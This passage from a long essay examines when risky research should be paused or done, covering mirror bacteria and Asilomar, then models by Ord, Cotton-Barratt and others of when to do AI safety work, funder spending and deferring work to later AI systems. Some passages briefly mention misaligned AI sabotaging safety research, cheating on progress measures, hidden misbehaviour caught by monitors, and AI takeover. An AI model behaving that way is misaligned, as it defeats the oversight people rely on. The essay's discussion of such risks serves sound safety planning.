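Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but chemists can already make some of its parts.

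In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala et al., 2024), published in *Science*, 38 scientists argued that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, a cell built from mirror images of the molecules in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, and might fail to detect a mirror version. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably could not infect it either. It might therefore cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with little to stop it. Some of the 38 had previously hoped to create mirror cells themselves.

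They based this on a technical report of about 300 pages that drew on immunology, ecology and experiments with mirror molecules. This evidence is indirect, and the most direct test, exposing an animal to a mirror bacterium, would require creating one. They estimated that doing so was at least a decade away, so a finding of danger could still stop the work before anyone had invested heavily in it.

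Adamala and colleagues proposed that scientists continue to make mirror molecules, some of which may become useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. They asked funders not to support attempts to create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that these would be safe. Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, they did not accept weakened strains as a solution, because containment might fail or someone might remove it. In 2025, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee also recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror life.

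The dispute over intermediate steps is harder to settle. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make mirror proteins much easier to produce. Banning it would give up real benefits, but building it would remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell and leave less time to stop later.

### Why the orders differed

The bomb's designers could use theory because the physics was simple enough for them to put an upper limit on the danger. Biologists in 1974 could not calculate whether a gut bacterium would spread cancer, so they had to rely on containment, and it took them almost eight years from Pollack's warning to publish the polyoma results. Mirror life falls between the two, since indirect evidence can show that the danger is plausible but probably cannot rule it out.

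The number of people who can run the experiment also affects how long an answer stays useful. One order could have cancelled the 1945 test. The 1974 moratorium needed the agreement of competing laboratories in many countries. It held for seven months among a small profession that depended heavily on public grants. A ban on mirror bacteria would have to hold for decades. AI developers are also numerous and competitive, but most leading ones do not depend on public grants.

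Waiting meant giving up the least for mirror bacteria, which have few known uses that mirror molecules alone could not serve. It meant giving up more for recombinant DNA, which soon enabled bacteria to make human insulin. For the bomb, the calculation took almost no effort, but acting on an unfavorable result would have meant giving up the weapon while its makers feared that Germany might build one.

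All these histories share a selection problem, because only survivors can write them. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each ran an experiment with an even chance of destroying them. About 500 would survive, and historians in each would record that the experiment had been safe. So the fact that the air did not catch fire in 1945 is poor evidence that the risk was small. The physics is better evidence, including a fuller calculation in 1979 at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, which found that no bomb could set off a self-sustaining reaction in the Earth's air or oceans.

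The problem is less serious for recombinant DNA. Most of the feared accidents, such as a local epidemic or a cluster of cancers, would have left many people alive to record them. Talbot reported in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. This is real evidence of safety, but it does not settle whether the moratorium was wise. Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge Asilomar by the later absence of disasters or by the later benefits, since the participants could not have known of either.

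Survivable mistakes such as Castle Bravo are a better guide to how much to trust a safety argument, because historians can use them to estimate how often careful experts overlook something important.

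## Which work is worth more early when the deadline is unknown?

The physicists of 1945 knew roughly when the first bomb would be ready, and so how long they had to check their reasoning. AI safety researchers do not know their deadline, the date when AI will become powerful enough to cause an unrecoverable loss. It could be two years away or fifty, and the best use of this year depends on which.

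### Ord's five considerations

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Ord (2014) asked how the value of an hour's work on existential risk depends on when someone does it. He found one reason to wait and four reasons to start early.

| Consideration | What it means | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | The further off a danger is, the less people know about its form and how to prevent it | Later work |
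| Course setting | Correcting a mistaken plan saves more effort the sooner it happens | Earlier work |
| Self-improvement | People who learn a skill sooner can use it for longer | Earlier work |
| Growth | Savings earn interest, and recruits bring in more recruits | Earlier work |
| Serial depth | Some research has stages that must follow one another | Earlier work |

Nearsightedness applies mostly to research on a specific danger. Someone who spends ten years making AI safer may learn afterwards that AI was not the main danger, that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that other people would have done the work anyway. Money, skills and political influence carry less of this risk because people can use them for whatever turns out to matter. Ord thought an early hour spent recruiting might well produce 100 later hours of work, although growth slows once a movement has reached the people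 who are easiest to interest.

He therefore recommended more course setting, training and growth over the following decade, and more direct research in later decades. He thought it quite plausible that direct research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or course setting was worth ten times as much. He reached these figures by judgement rather than calculation.

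Ord allowed some exceptions, since early research could show whether a risk was credible, win academic respect for the field, or help with fundraising. Readers who commented in 2014 went further. One argued that doing interesting research is a better way to attract researchers than talking about research, which attracts people who like to talk about it. Another pointed out that if AI might arrive in either 10 or 50 years, and most safety research was going to happen after year 20, then anyone working now would do a large share of the research that could help if AI arrived in 10.

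### Why an early deadline counts for more than its probability

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this last point into a general argument. Many people will be able to work on a danger that arrives in fifty years, but only people working now can do anything about one that arrives in five. If each extra year of work on a problem helps less than the one before, an extra year helps most on problems that will get little work in total.

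How fast the benefit falls depends on what people believe about the difficulty of the problem. Suppose that solving it could take anything from *A* to *B* researcher-years, and that each tenfold range is equally likely, so that 10 to 100 is as likely as 100 to 1,000. If people complete *x* researcher-years before the deadline, their chance of having solved it is

P(*x*) = ln(*x*/*A*) / ln(*B*/*A*),

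and one more researcher-year raises that chance by about

P′(*x*) = 1 / [*x* ln(*B*/*A*)].

The returns are logarithmic. Every doubling of the total years of work adds the same amount to the chance of success, so the value of one extra year is inversely proportional to the total.

A problem might need anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years of work. If the deadline is early and people complete only 1,000 researcher-years before it, they have a 50 per cent chance of solving the problem, and one more year adds about 0.011 percentage points. If the deadline is late and they complete 10,000, the chance is 75 per cent and one more year adds about 0.0011 points. An extra year of work that helps only if the deadline is early is therefore worth as much as one that helps only if it is late, even when the probability of an early deadline is just 1 in 11. If that probability is 20 per cent, the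 year that helps in the early case is worth 2.5 times as much.

Research that would help whether the deadline is early or late counts in both cases if it is done now, but only in the late case if it is done after the early date. On the same figures, doing it now is worth 3.5 times as much as doing it after that date. Nearsightedness reduces this advantage less than one might expect, because people can already see a near deadline fairly clearly. Even if today's research is only a tenth as useful as later research when the deadline is late, as Ord suggested, it is still worth 2.6 times as much overall, provided it is fully useful when the deadline is early.

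### Cotton-Barratt's two models

Cotton-Barratt compared safety work for AI that arrives "soon", within 20 years of 2015, with work for AI that arrives "later", in the 50 years after that. His first model covers only the direct value of the work:

*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S).

S and L stand for soon and later. *v* is the value of a little extra work, *p* is the chance of facing each case, *n* is the usefulness of present-day work, and *r* is the total work people will have done before AI arrives. The last ratio is inverted because returns to work are logarithmic.

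The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that the total grows exponentially until the deadline. Anyone who raises the total done so far by 1 per cent then raises every later total by 1 per cent as well. With logarithmic returns, a 1 per cent increase adds the same chance of success whenever the deadline comes. One extra unit of work is a larger percentage of a small stock, so its value depends on *h*, the work already done:

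*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *h*(L)/*h*(S).

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked. Eight people estimated the first ratio after a discussion, and five estimated each of the other ratios without discussion.

| Ratio | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI soon ÷ chance of AI later | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Usefulness of present work, soon ÷ later | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
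| Total work before AI arrives, later ÷ soon | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done, later ÷ soon | 3 | 1 to 10 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so work for early AI is about three times as valuable as work for later AI. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work for later AI is about one and a half times as valuable as work for early AI. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two, because present work attracts some future work but not as much as the growth model assumes.

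Changing one estimate can reverse either model's answer. In the first model, replacing the 10 with the lowest estimate, 1.4, gives 0.46 and favours later AI. In the growth model, replacing 0.22 with the highest estimate, 1.7, gives 5.1 and favours early AI. If every input is set to its lowest or highest value, the first model's results range from 0.12 to 153.

The answer also depends on the assumption of logarithmic returns, as Cotton-Barratt warned. If the value of an extra year fell with the square root of the total, the factor of 10 would shrink to 3.2 and the first model would give 1.04, which is close to even. The models are too uncertain to settle which case deserves more work, but they show that the low probability of early AI is a poor reason to ignore it. Cotton-Barratt suspected that people would neglect it anyway, because it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years on work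 that will probably look wasted afterwards.

### Long chains of research

Both models treat all researcher-years as interchangeable, but 100 people can't always do in one year what one person could do in 100 years. Ord included this under serial depth, the consideration he was least sure of. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most.

In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares (2022) thinks the delays could be much longer. In his simplified example, making a powerful AI system safe takes 1,000 researcher-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 form four serial chains, each of which takes 25 years however many people work on it. If powerful AI is 26 years away, researchers must start all four chains within a year. If they lose two years, they will fail even if they finish the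 other 900 researcher-years.

Soares classifies research on the behavior of existing AI systems as parallel work, since many people can make observations at once, but he considers finding the right concepts for a theory of minds serial work. He argues that fields in mathematics and physics often build up around slightly wrong ideas until a new generation learns those ideas, sees what is wrong with them and replaces them. If AI safety needs three such rounds, no amount of money could fit them into five years.

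One reader objected that all his examples come from mathematics and theory, and that engineering speeds up greatly in wartime, when governments put more people on it. Someone in the same discussion replied that AI safety is not yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that large numbers of engineers will be useful once someone has worked out what to build. Much therefore depends on whether making AI safe requires a new theory or only many practical improvements to existing methods, and nobody has settled this. The figure of 25 years in the example is only illustrative.

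Serial work also changes the argument about early deadlines. A 25-year chain is no help if AI arrives in ten years, even if people have done little other work by then, so it has value only if AI arrives after the chain is finished. If the deadline has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, a 25-year chain that starts today has a 28 per cent chance of finishing in time, compared with 77 per cent for a five-year project. To be the better choice, the finished chain would have to be worth nearly three times as much as the finished shorter project.

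If the chain is worth doing, though, people should start it promptly. A year's delay lowers its chance of finishing in time from 28 to 26 per cent, and hiring more people later cannot make up the loss, as it often can for a delayed parallel project. If a serial project and a parallel one are equally valuable, a team that expects to have more staff later should start the serial one first.

An unfinished chain of research may still be useful if AI systems can continue it, as *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues. But AI systems would not remove every delay. Trammell (2026) notes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but do not make each one shorter.

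### How fast should funders spend?

Funders face a similar choice, because money they save can grow but does nothing for safety if AI arrives before they spend it. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk, assumed to be about $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Each extra dollar spent in a year buys less than the one before, and influence becomes more expensive as more people compete for it.

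Research and influence together make up the funder's "preparedness". The chance of success rises with preparedness, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The model scores a spending plan by multiplying the chance that AI arrives in each year by the chance of success in that year, then adding up the results. Later years get less weight because some other catastrophe might come first. The table gives the average share of the money that the best plan spends per year from 2022 to 2030.

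| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

(Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure where the table has a range.)

They concluded that funders should spend at least 5 per cent a year, and in some cases up to 35 per cent, when the actual rate was at most 3 per cent. A harder problem calls for faster spending if AI is close and slower spending if it is far away. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. When the problem is hard, a little preparedness achieves almost nothing, so a funder with plenty of time does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. A funder that expects AI in 2030 doesn't have time to save first.

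Getting the spending rate right was usually 5 to 15 per cent better than spending each year's investment growth. Advance warning made a larger difference. The score rose by 56 per cent if funders learned a year ahead that AI was about to arrive and could spend the last 20 per cent of their money in that year.

These figures date from 2022. Cook and Corlouer assumed the money would grow by 20 per cent a year at first, and they named the FTX Foundation as one of the main funders. The cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. Saved money can disappear, which is another reason to spend early. They also admitted they had modelled other people's safety research poorly, which matters more the further away AI is. Their finding that funders should spend faster when they expect AI sooner is more reliable than any of the percentages.

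### What current forecasts imply

In 2014, Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers surveyed. That left 25 to 35 years for recruits to join, learn and do the research. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay for the research organisation Forethought, he gives a median of 2038 and an 80 per cent chance that the date is between 3 and 100 years away.

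The table compares his forecast with three others he discusses. The last column shows the chance that a five-year project started in 2026 would finish in time, as far as it can be worked out from each forecast.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Five-year project in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic (2025) | AI comparable to a new country of highly intelligent people | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 | Close to 0 |
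| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks | Median 2030 | 37–50% |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that doubles the rate of progress | Median 2038 | 80% |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 | Over 50% |

The forecasters are predicting different events, so some of their disagreement is about definitions. But each also allows for a wide range of dates. Kokotajlo expects AI early but gives a 10 per cent chance that it is more than 25 years away. Ord argues that nobody should plan around a single year, because informed people disagree so much and are so unsure.

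A simple calculation shows how the forecasts affect the choice between direct work and training. Suppose a senior researcher can spend a year either on research or on training students, who will then do three extra researcher-years of work, all of it more than five years from now. Let *q* be the chance that the deadline is more than five years away. Suppose people will complete 1,000 researcher-years in total if the deadline is sooner than that and 5,000 if it is later. With logarithmic returns, the two choices are worth, in proportion,

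research now = (1 − *q*)/1,000 + *q*/5,000

training = 3*q*/5,000.

Training is better only if *q* is above 71 per cent. For someone who accepts Ord's 80 per cent, training students is therefore worth a third more than research. On Kokotajlo's forecast, research now is worth two to three times as much as training, and on Amodei's, training is worth almost nothing. Erdil's median does not determine *q*, but such a late date probably favours training.

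Without diminishing returns, training would have been better whenever *q* was above 33 per cent. Diminishing returns raise the threshold because, as Cotton-Barratt points out, direct work counts for more when little time remains. Ord now accepts this. He writes that safety research is probably more neglected today than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

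The return on training or field-building matters as much as the date. If the year produced ten later researcher-years instead of three, the threshold would fall to 36 per cent, and field-building would be slightly better even on Kokotajlo's forecast. One of Ord's examples of a high return is AI governance. Ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe was trying to found the field, Ord had not heard of it, and it now has hundreds of practitioners. But Ord chose his examples because they succeeded, and the average attempt to found a field or a movement must achieve much less.

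Ord thinks that the world prepares too little for early AI, while people who already work on AI safety may neglect projects that take five years or more. A reader who commented on *Broad Timelines* disagreed about the second group, arguing that work for early AI usually remains useful if AI comes late, whereas work for late AI is less useful if AI comes early. If that is right, someone who is unsure of the date should lean towards the early case. The reader's claim is more plausible for methods of testing and controlling today's systems than for a plan that depends on which companies lead in 2027.

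Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds that the answer depends on a person's skills and resources. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Experienced researchers who can start at once probably do most to prevent an AI takeover in the 2027 case, when there is no time to train anyone else. Funders probably do more by planning for about 2035, because new organisations need time before they can use large sums well.

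The note also estimates how good the future would be if people did prevent a takeover. That future is 29 per cent more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case by one set of estimates and 54 per cent by the other, mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. Before allowing for how likely each date is, a researcher should therefore focus on the 2027 case only if she can reduce the risk by at least that much more in that case. The estimates are fragile, and according to the note, making them on a different day could have changed the ranking.

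### Was the 2014 advice right?

In January 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible, featured Ord's essay again and asked whether the community had followed the right priorities over the past decade. Readers could vote on whether it should have put more into its own growth and less into research. One supporter of growth wrote that the community still had too little talent and power for the problems it had taken on, and that other projects had repeatedly drawn people and money away from successful recruiting. He added that he could not be very confident, because the decade's research had been very successful. These are a few comments from people already in the community, so they are weak evidence either way.

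The history of AI is better evidence, and it supports Ord on nearsightedness. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Anyone who tried in 2014 to make a particular kind of AI safe would probably have chosen the wrong kind. People in the fields and organisations founded in those years could turn to language models when the models arrived.

Ord's dates have held up less well. Over five years, the average forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus of the time left until human-level AI fell from about 50 years to about 5. A student who began a long course of training in 2014, expecting to do her main work in the 2040s, may have much less time than she planned for. Ord also meant his advice to put growth first for one decade, which ended in 2024. By his own schedule, the emphasis should now be moving towards direct research, and his latest median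 forecast leaves 12 years for it.

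## Which AI safety work can be left to later AI systems?

By the time AI can cause an unrecoverable loss, it may also be able to do much of the research people now do to prevent one. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and most leading AI companies say they plan to automate at least some of their safety work. Anyone choosing a project today therefore has to consider whether an AI system could do the same work later at a fraction of the cost and still finish in time.

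### The case for deferral

On 23 February 2026, Lizka, a researcher at Forethought, posted *Which questions can’t we punt?* on the Effective Altruism Forum on behalf of a group. To punt a question is to defer it. The group focuses mainly on AI strategy, or research on what people should do about advanced AI, but also applies the argument to safety, law and ethics.

Researchers have more open questions than they can answer now, but at some point AI will give them far more capacity. Suppose people put 100 researcher-years into a question, and AI systems then do the equivalent of another 10,000 before anyone has to act on the answer. If returns are logarithmic, one more researcher-year today is worth about 1 per cent of what it would be worth without the AI systems (1/10,100 instead of 1/100). The group concludes that people should now concentrate on decisions they will have to make before the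 AI help arrives, and on making that help arrive sooner or work better.

They date the arrival of help to a month or two after the world's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's level, to allow time for the new capacity to produce results. Their rough guess is that this is five years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years.

The argument assumes that AI progresses fairly continuously, so that moderately capable systems can help with the problems that extremely capable ones will raise. If AI went from today's level to superintelligence in a few weeks, people would have almost no time to use the systems in between.

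The group reverses the usual burden of proof for questions about the later stages of AI. Researchers should assume that such a question can wait unless they have a particular reason to work on it now. It is not enough that the topic is important and few people study it.

| Area | Leave for later | Do now |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of superintelligent AI | Plans that assume it arrives in a world much like today's | Study the risks from earlier systems, and try to build systems safe enough to trust with harder problems |
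| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI, and what purposes legal systems serve today |
| Coups | Preventing coups that only strong AI makes possible | Guard against nearer-term seizures of power, and build coalitions against later ones |
| Space | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | A limited amount of work on concepts and on what might happen first |
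| Deals with AI systems | Exactly which goals would lead a hostile AI to accept a deal | Whether AI systems able to make deals will exist before people want to offer them |
| AI welfare | How companies should respond to each kind of statement an AI makes about itself | When AI systems might deserve moral concern, and which early decisions would be hard to reverse |
| Acausal trade (cooperation between parties that cannot communicate) | Detailed arguments | Basic concepts, and whether any case matters early |

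Much of what the group would study now concerns the next few years. They want to know which effects of AI will come first, whether AI systems might seek power before they are superintelligent, and which checks on political power will stop working once AI does much of the work of government and business. They would also look a little further ahead, at what would leave people well placed when the early period ends. But they doubt that anyone can reason reliably backwards from the distant future, and suggest looking no further than the point when the world economy has grown a hundredfold.

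They would also work on some very abstract questions now, such as what sort of thing an AI system is, rather than leave them to later AI. AI may learn to do strategic research with existing concepts before it can devise better ones. If so, good concepts developed now would improve much of the later AI work. Some abstract questions may also need a long series of steps that must be done in order. The group's example is how beings of vastly different size and ability could live together on healthy terms. The answer may not matter for a long time, but reaching it could require new theory.

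Even when a question can wait, they recommend a low-effort first attempt at it, in case they are wrong about how long it can wait. One reader added another reason to do some of the work early. Researchers who have tried a question themselves may be better at judging an AI system's answer to it, just as people find it easier to hire for a job they know how to do.

### How much should deferral count?

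In the discussion below the essay, Ord agreed that later AI work is an important consideration but thought the group had given it too much weight. Nobody can be sure which topics AI will take over in time. Rapid progress might happen inside one company that never does the work, while outsiders lack access to the best tools. AI might become very good at engineering long before it is good at philosophy. People might also need an answer sooner than they expected, because new ideas take time to win acceptance.

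Let *q* be the chance that AI does so much work on a topic that today's work becomes redundant, and let *v* be what today's work would be worth otherwise. Its expected value is then about

(1 − *q*)*v*.

If *q* is 50 per cent, today's work loses half its value, and if *q* is 90 per cent, it loses nine-tenths. Losing half often won't change which project a researcher should choose, because the best project in one category is quite often more than twice as good as the best in another.

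The same factor determines how to divide effort among topics. With logarithmic returns, if *x*ᵢ is the total work on topic *i*, one more unit of work there is worth (1 − *q*ᵢ)*v*ᵢ/*x*ᵢ. The best division makes this value equal for every topic, since otherwise moving someone from one topic to another would help. Each topic's share of the work should therefore be proportional to (1 − *q*ᵢ)*v*ᵢ. Suppose 16 researchers are divided among three equally important topics, and the chances that later AI will make the work redundant are 0, 50 and 90 per cent. Ten researchers should work on the first topic, five on the second and one on the third. Topics that later AI will probably make redundant thus get fewer researchers but are not dropped. This division puts more people on the later stages than the group's low-effort first attempts would.

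Ord noted that he had simplified by assuming that AI does either an overwhelming amount of work or none that matters. Relaxing this assumption can strengthen his point. Let *m* be the amount of later AI work on a topic, as a multiple of the human work before it. An extra unit of human work then keeps 1/(1 + *m*) of its value. If *m* is equally likely to be 0, 1, 9 or 99, human work keeps an average of

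(1 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.01) ÷ 4 = 40 per cent.

The average of *m* is about 27, and putting that single figure into the formula would give only 3.5 per cent. Arrow and Fisher warned in 1974 against the same mistake of using only the average.

The group accepted Ord's mathematics but questioned whether a simple discount was the right way to use it. Work on a deferred topic is useful mainly if AI help does not come in time, so they would plan specifically for that case. They expect it to be considerably worse than the case in which help arrives, but they are unsure whether people today have more influence over it or less. The answer could matter as much as *q*. If a year's work achieves three times as much in that case as researchers had assumed, a topic with a *q* of 90 per cent keeps 30 per cent of its value instead of 10. If it achieves only a third as much, the topic keeps about 3 per cent.

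People may also be able to make AI help more likely. Suppose a problem has an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome with AI help and a 40 per cent chance without it. A year of direct work on the problem raises the chance without help to 41 per cent and leaves the chance with help unchanged. If there is a 50 per cent chance that help arrives, the direct work adds half a point to the overall chance of a good outcome. A year spent making help more likely is better if it raises the chance of help by more than 1.25 points. If help is already 90 per cent likely, a rise of more than 0.25 points is enough, although it may be harder to achieve.

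The remaining disagreement is about how high *q* can reasonably be. Ord finds it hard to be more than 90 per cent confident that AI will do a very large amount of work on an important question before people need the answer. The group thinks higher confidence is sometimes justified. They suggest that people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that the world would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon.

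That analogy works well for dividing up galaxies, which nobody will need to do soon. It works less well for aligning the first systems that could take control from people, because those systems might arrive before the AI systems that could help align them, or soon after. A high *q* is reasonable only when help will arrive long before anyone needs the answer.

### Which research will AI speed up first?

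AI will speed up some kinds of research before others. One forecast covers five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research, which makes AI more powerful, and predicts the order in which AI will speed them up tenfold.

If capabilities research speeds up tenfold in 2030 and alignment research doesn't until 2032, capabilities research will make 20 years' progress by 2032 and alignment research only two. If the dates were reversed, researchers might solve the main safety problems before they urgently need the answers.

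The forecaster rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A high rating means the factor makes it easier for AI to speed up work in the area. The table gives the weight of each factor and the average rating for each group of five areas.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success or failure | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Shortage of labour, not of computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
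| Routine engineering, not new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Commercial incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little risk that a misaligned AI sabotages the work | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Papers and code to train on | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| **Weighted average** | | **5.21** | **6.45** |

Alignment theory scores lowest of the ten areas, at 4.04. It gets the maximum rating for computing power because it needs hardly any, but it depends on new insights, and researchers have trouble telling whether they are making progress. Scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI on work too difficult for people to check directly, scores 4.76. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, scores 5.53. AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from a system that intends it, scores 5.78, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities score 5.93. Agent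 scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, scores highest, at 7.35. The search for better pre-training algorithms, at 5.37, is the only capabilities area that scores below some of the safety areas, because its experiments need so much computing power.

Most of the gap between the two averages comes from feedback. Without that factor, the averages would be 5.9 for safety and 6.0 for capabilities. If safety researchers could judge their results as easily as capabilities researchers can, the safety average would rise to about 6.4 and the gap would almost disappear. The gap would remain if the forecaster had given feedback a slightly different weight, but other changes to the weights could reverse it. Computing power is the one factor that strongly favours safety, and if its weight were 5.5 instead of 2.5, safety would come out slightly ahead.

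The ratings are opinions. The forecaster spent about a week on the question and averaged their own ratings, weighted at five-eighths, with those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The method gives no dates and doesn't account for how easily each field can divide its work among many AI systems in parallel. A sufficiently capable AI might also speed up all ten areas at almost the same time, which would make the order matter much less. Direct measurement would be better than ratings, but asking researchers how much AI helps them is unreliable. A study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that such estimates can be very wrong.

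The forecast still helps identify what makes research hard to automate. It suggests that conceptual alignment work is the riskiest to defer, because AI help with it may come late. Much of AI strategy is also conceptual, and its researchers rarely get clear feedback, so the hundredfold increase the group expects may come later for strategy than for engineering.

Help from later AI systems may come too late for the most dangerous period. Systems only about as capable as people have few ways to threaten humanity's survival, since they would find it hard to build up power unnoticed. By the time AI is far more capable than people, earlier systems may have worked out how to make it safe. On this view, the danger is greatest in between, when AI is mildly or moderately superintelligent. By then, AI may have automated some fields to a superhuman level and others hardly at all. If safety research is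 among the less automated fields, developers will have to spend a larger share of their effort on it to stay safe.

AI systems could develop philosophical judgement late, because philosophy has few agreed answers to train them on. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 27 per cent chance that the problem of making AI philosophically competent would be solved five years after human-level AI arrives. The question is unusual for the site, so the figure deserves little weight.

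### Work with a long lead time

AI can shorten the thinking in a project much more than it can shorten construction or negotiation. Suppose AI help arrives in *H* years, people need the finished work in *N* years, and the work still takes *L* years with AI help. People can safely leave all of it to AI only if

*H* + *L* ≤ *N*.

If AI can help in five years and the work is needed in six, a strategy paper that AI can write in a week can wait. A network for detecting new diseases that takes three years to build, even with AI designing it, would be two years late if people waited for that help. To finish on time, they would have to start building it within the next three years.

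Strategy is unusually suitable for deferral because it is almost entirely thinking. Much other preparation takes more than thinking, as a reader of the group's essay pointed out about biological monitoring and defences. Building a coalition also takes time, because people have to learn to trust one another and accept new ideas. The group expects many people to be slow to take strategic advice from AI even when it is good, so coalitions that form early may influence later decisions.

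Other people's decisions can also set an early deadline. Another reader agreed that detailed questions about AI welfare could wait, but argued that society might soon settle into bad norms for treating AI systems and find them hard to change. Research on low-effort ways to avoid this would have to be done before the norms form, even if later AI systems could do the same research better.

Nobody knows *H* or *N*, so when starting late could cause an unrecoverable loss, people should lean towards starting early, even if later AI systems could have done some of the work.

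### Checking what AI systems produce

People cannot leave safety research to AI until they have some way to tell good AI research from bad. *Which questions can’t we punt?* lists the danger of early systems "burying us in convincing-seeming slop" as one of the problems to study now. A misaligned system might also sabotage the work.

Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 safety proposals, of which 100 are sound. A check that accepts 90 per cent of the sound proposals and 20 per cent of the unsound ones would accept 90 sound proposals and 180 unsound ones, so a third of the accepted proposals would be sound. If the check accepted just 2 per cent of the unsound proposals, it would accept 18 of them, and 83 per cent of the accepted proposals would be sound. With the weaker check, ten times as many AI researchers would produce ten times as many accepted proposals, but two-thirds would still be unsound.

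People can use AI to help with the checking, but they can't simply ask the system that did the research whether its work can be trusted. They could use a weaker system that they have better reason to trust, provided they have tested it beforehand. Someone therefore has to develop measures of real progress, and find out how an AI system might cheat on them, before AI systems start producing large amounts of research. Clearer feedback would also make safety research easier to automate, though a system trained to score well on a poor measure may learn to do so without making anything safer.

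A good check would be most valuable for safety proposals that developers plan to rely on when they release a stronger system. As with the firm's safety test, a mediocre check of such a proposal could be worse than no check.

### Preparing to automate safety research

Some safety researchers argue that people should already use AI for safety work wherever it can help. They distinguish automating a process that people have designed from automating research itself, including the choice of ideas. The first is possible now for some tasks. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic used language models to write large sets of evaluations, and researchers now routinely do this for simple question-and-answer tests.

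The aim is to build processes that can use each new model as soon as it is ready. For example, one model might attempt hidden misbehaviour in a simulated office while a second tries to catch it, and developers would train the second on the cases it missed. A more capable model could then improve the monitoring without months of new engineering. If developers wait, they lose the safety work that the current model could have done, and the next model is less safe than it might have been.

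A case for a system's safety usually rests on a chain of assumptions, and if an early one is false, the work that depends on it may be useless. Teams should therefore try to automate work on the earliest assumptions first, as far as current models allow. Monitoring and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, are good candidates for early automation because they involve many small variations on a known method. Scalable oversight is less suited to it because it still depends more on new ideas.

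Work on a new kind of monitor may take people months now and a later AI system days, so most of these early tools will soon be obsolete. Their supporters accept this. They want to keep a lead of a few months or years, so that each generation of AI can help make the next one safer. Some of them think it plausible that a period of three months to three years will largely determine how AI development turns out, and in that case the lead could matter a great deal.

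Researchers can also write detailed proposals for AI systems to carry out later. This suits fields with many separate experiments better than fields where each step depends on the one before. Records of failed experiments and notes on how researchers reached their results would also be useful, because future systems could learn from them and few are public. Companies could give safety researchers the first month's use of each new model, or reserve a share of their computing power for automated safety work.

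Many of these tools would also speed up capabilities research. Software that runs safety experiments can often run other experiments, and training data that makes an AI better at safety research may make it better at everything. Choosing what to automate therefore matters as much as starting early. Tests of whether an AI is trying to deceive its supervisors probably favor safety over capabilities more than general research software does, because capabilities researchers have less use for them and already have clear measures of their own.

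One reader of the group's essay wondered whether strategy researchers should do any strategy themselves or only prepare to hand it over to later AI systems. The reader suspected that the choice might make little practical difference, because the best way to prepare might be to do a lot of strategy and so produce examples for AI systems to learn from.

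## Should safety research come before further AI development?

Help from later AI systems is useful only if it comes before a system that could cause an unrecoverable loss. Developers can make this order more likely by putting more effort into safety research, slowing AI development, or both.
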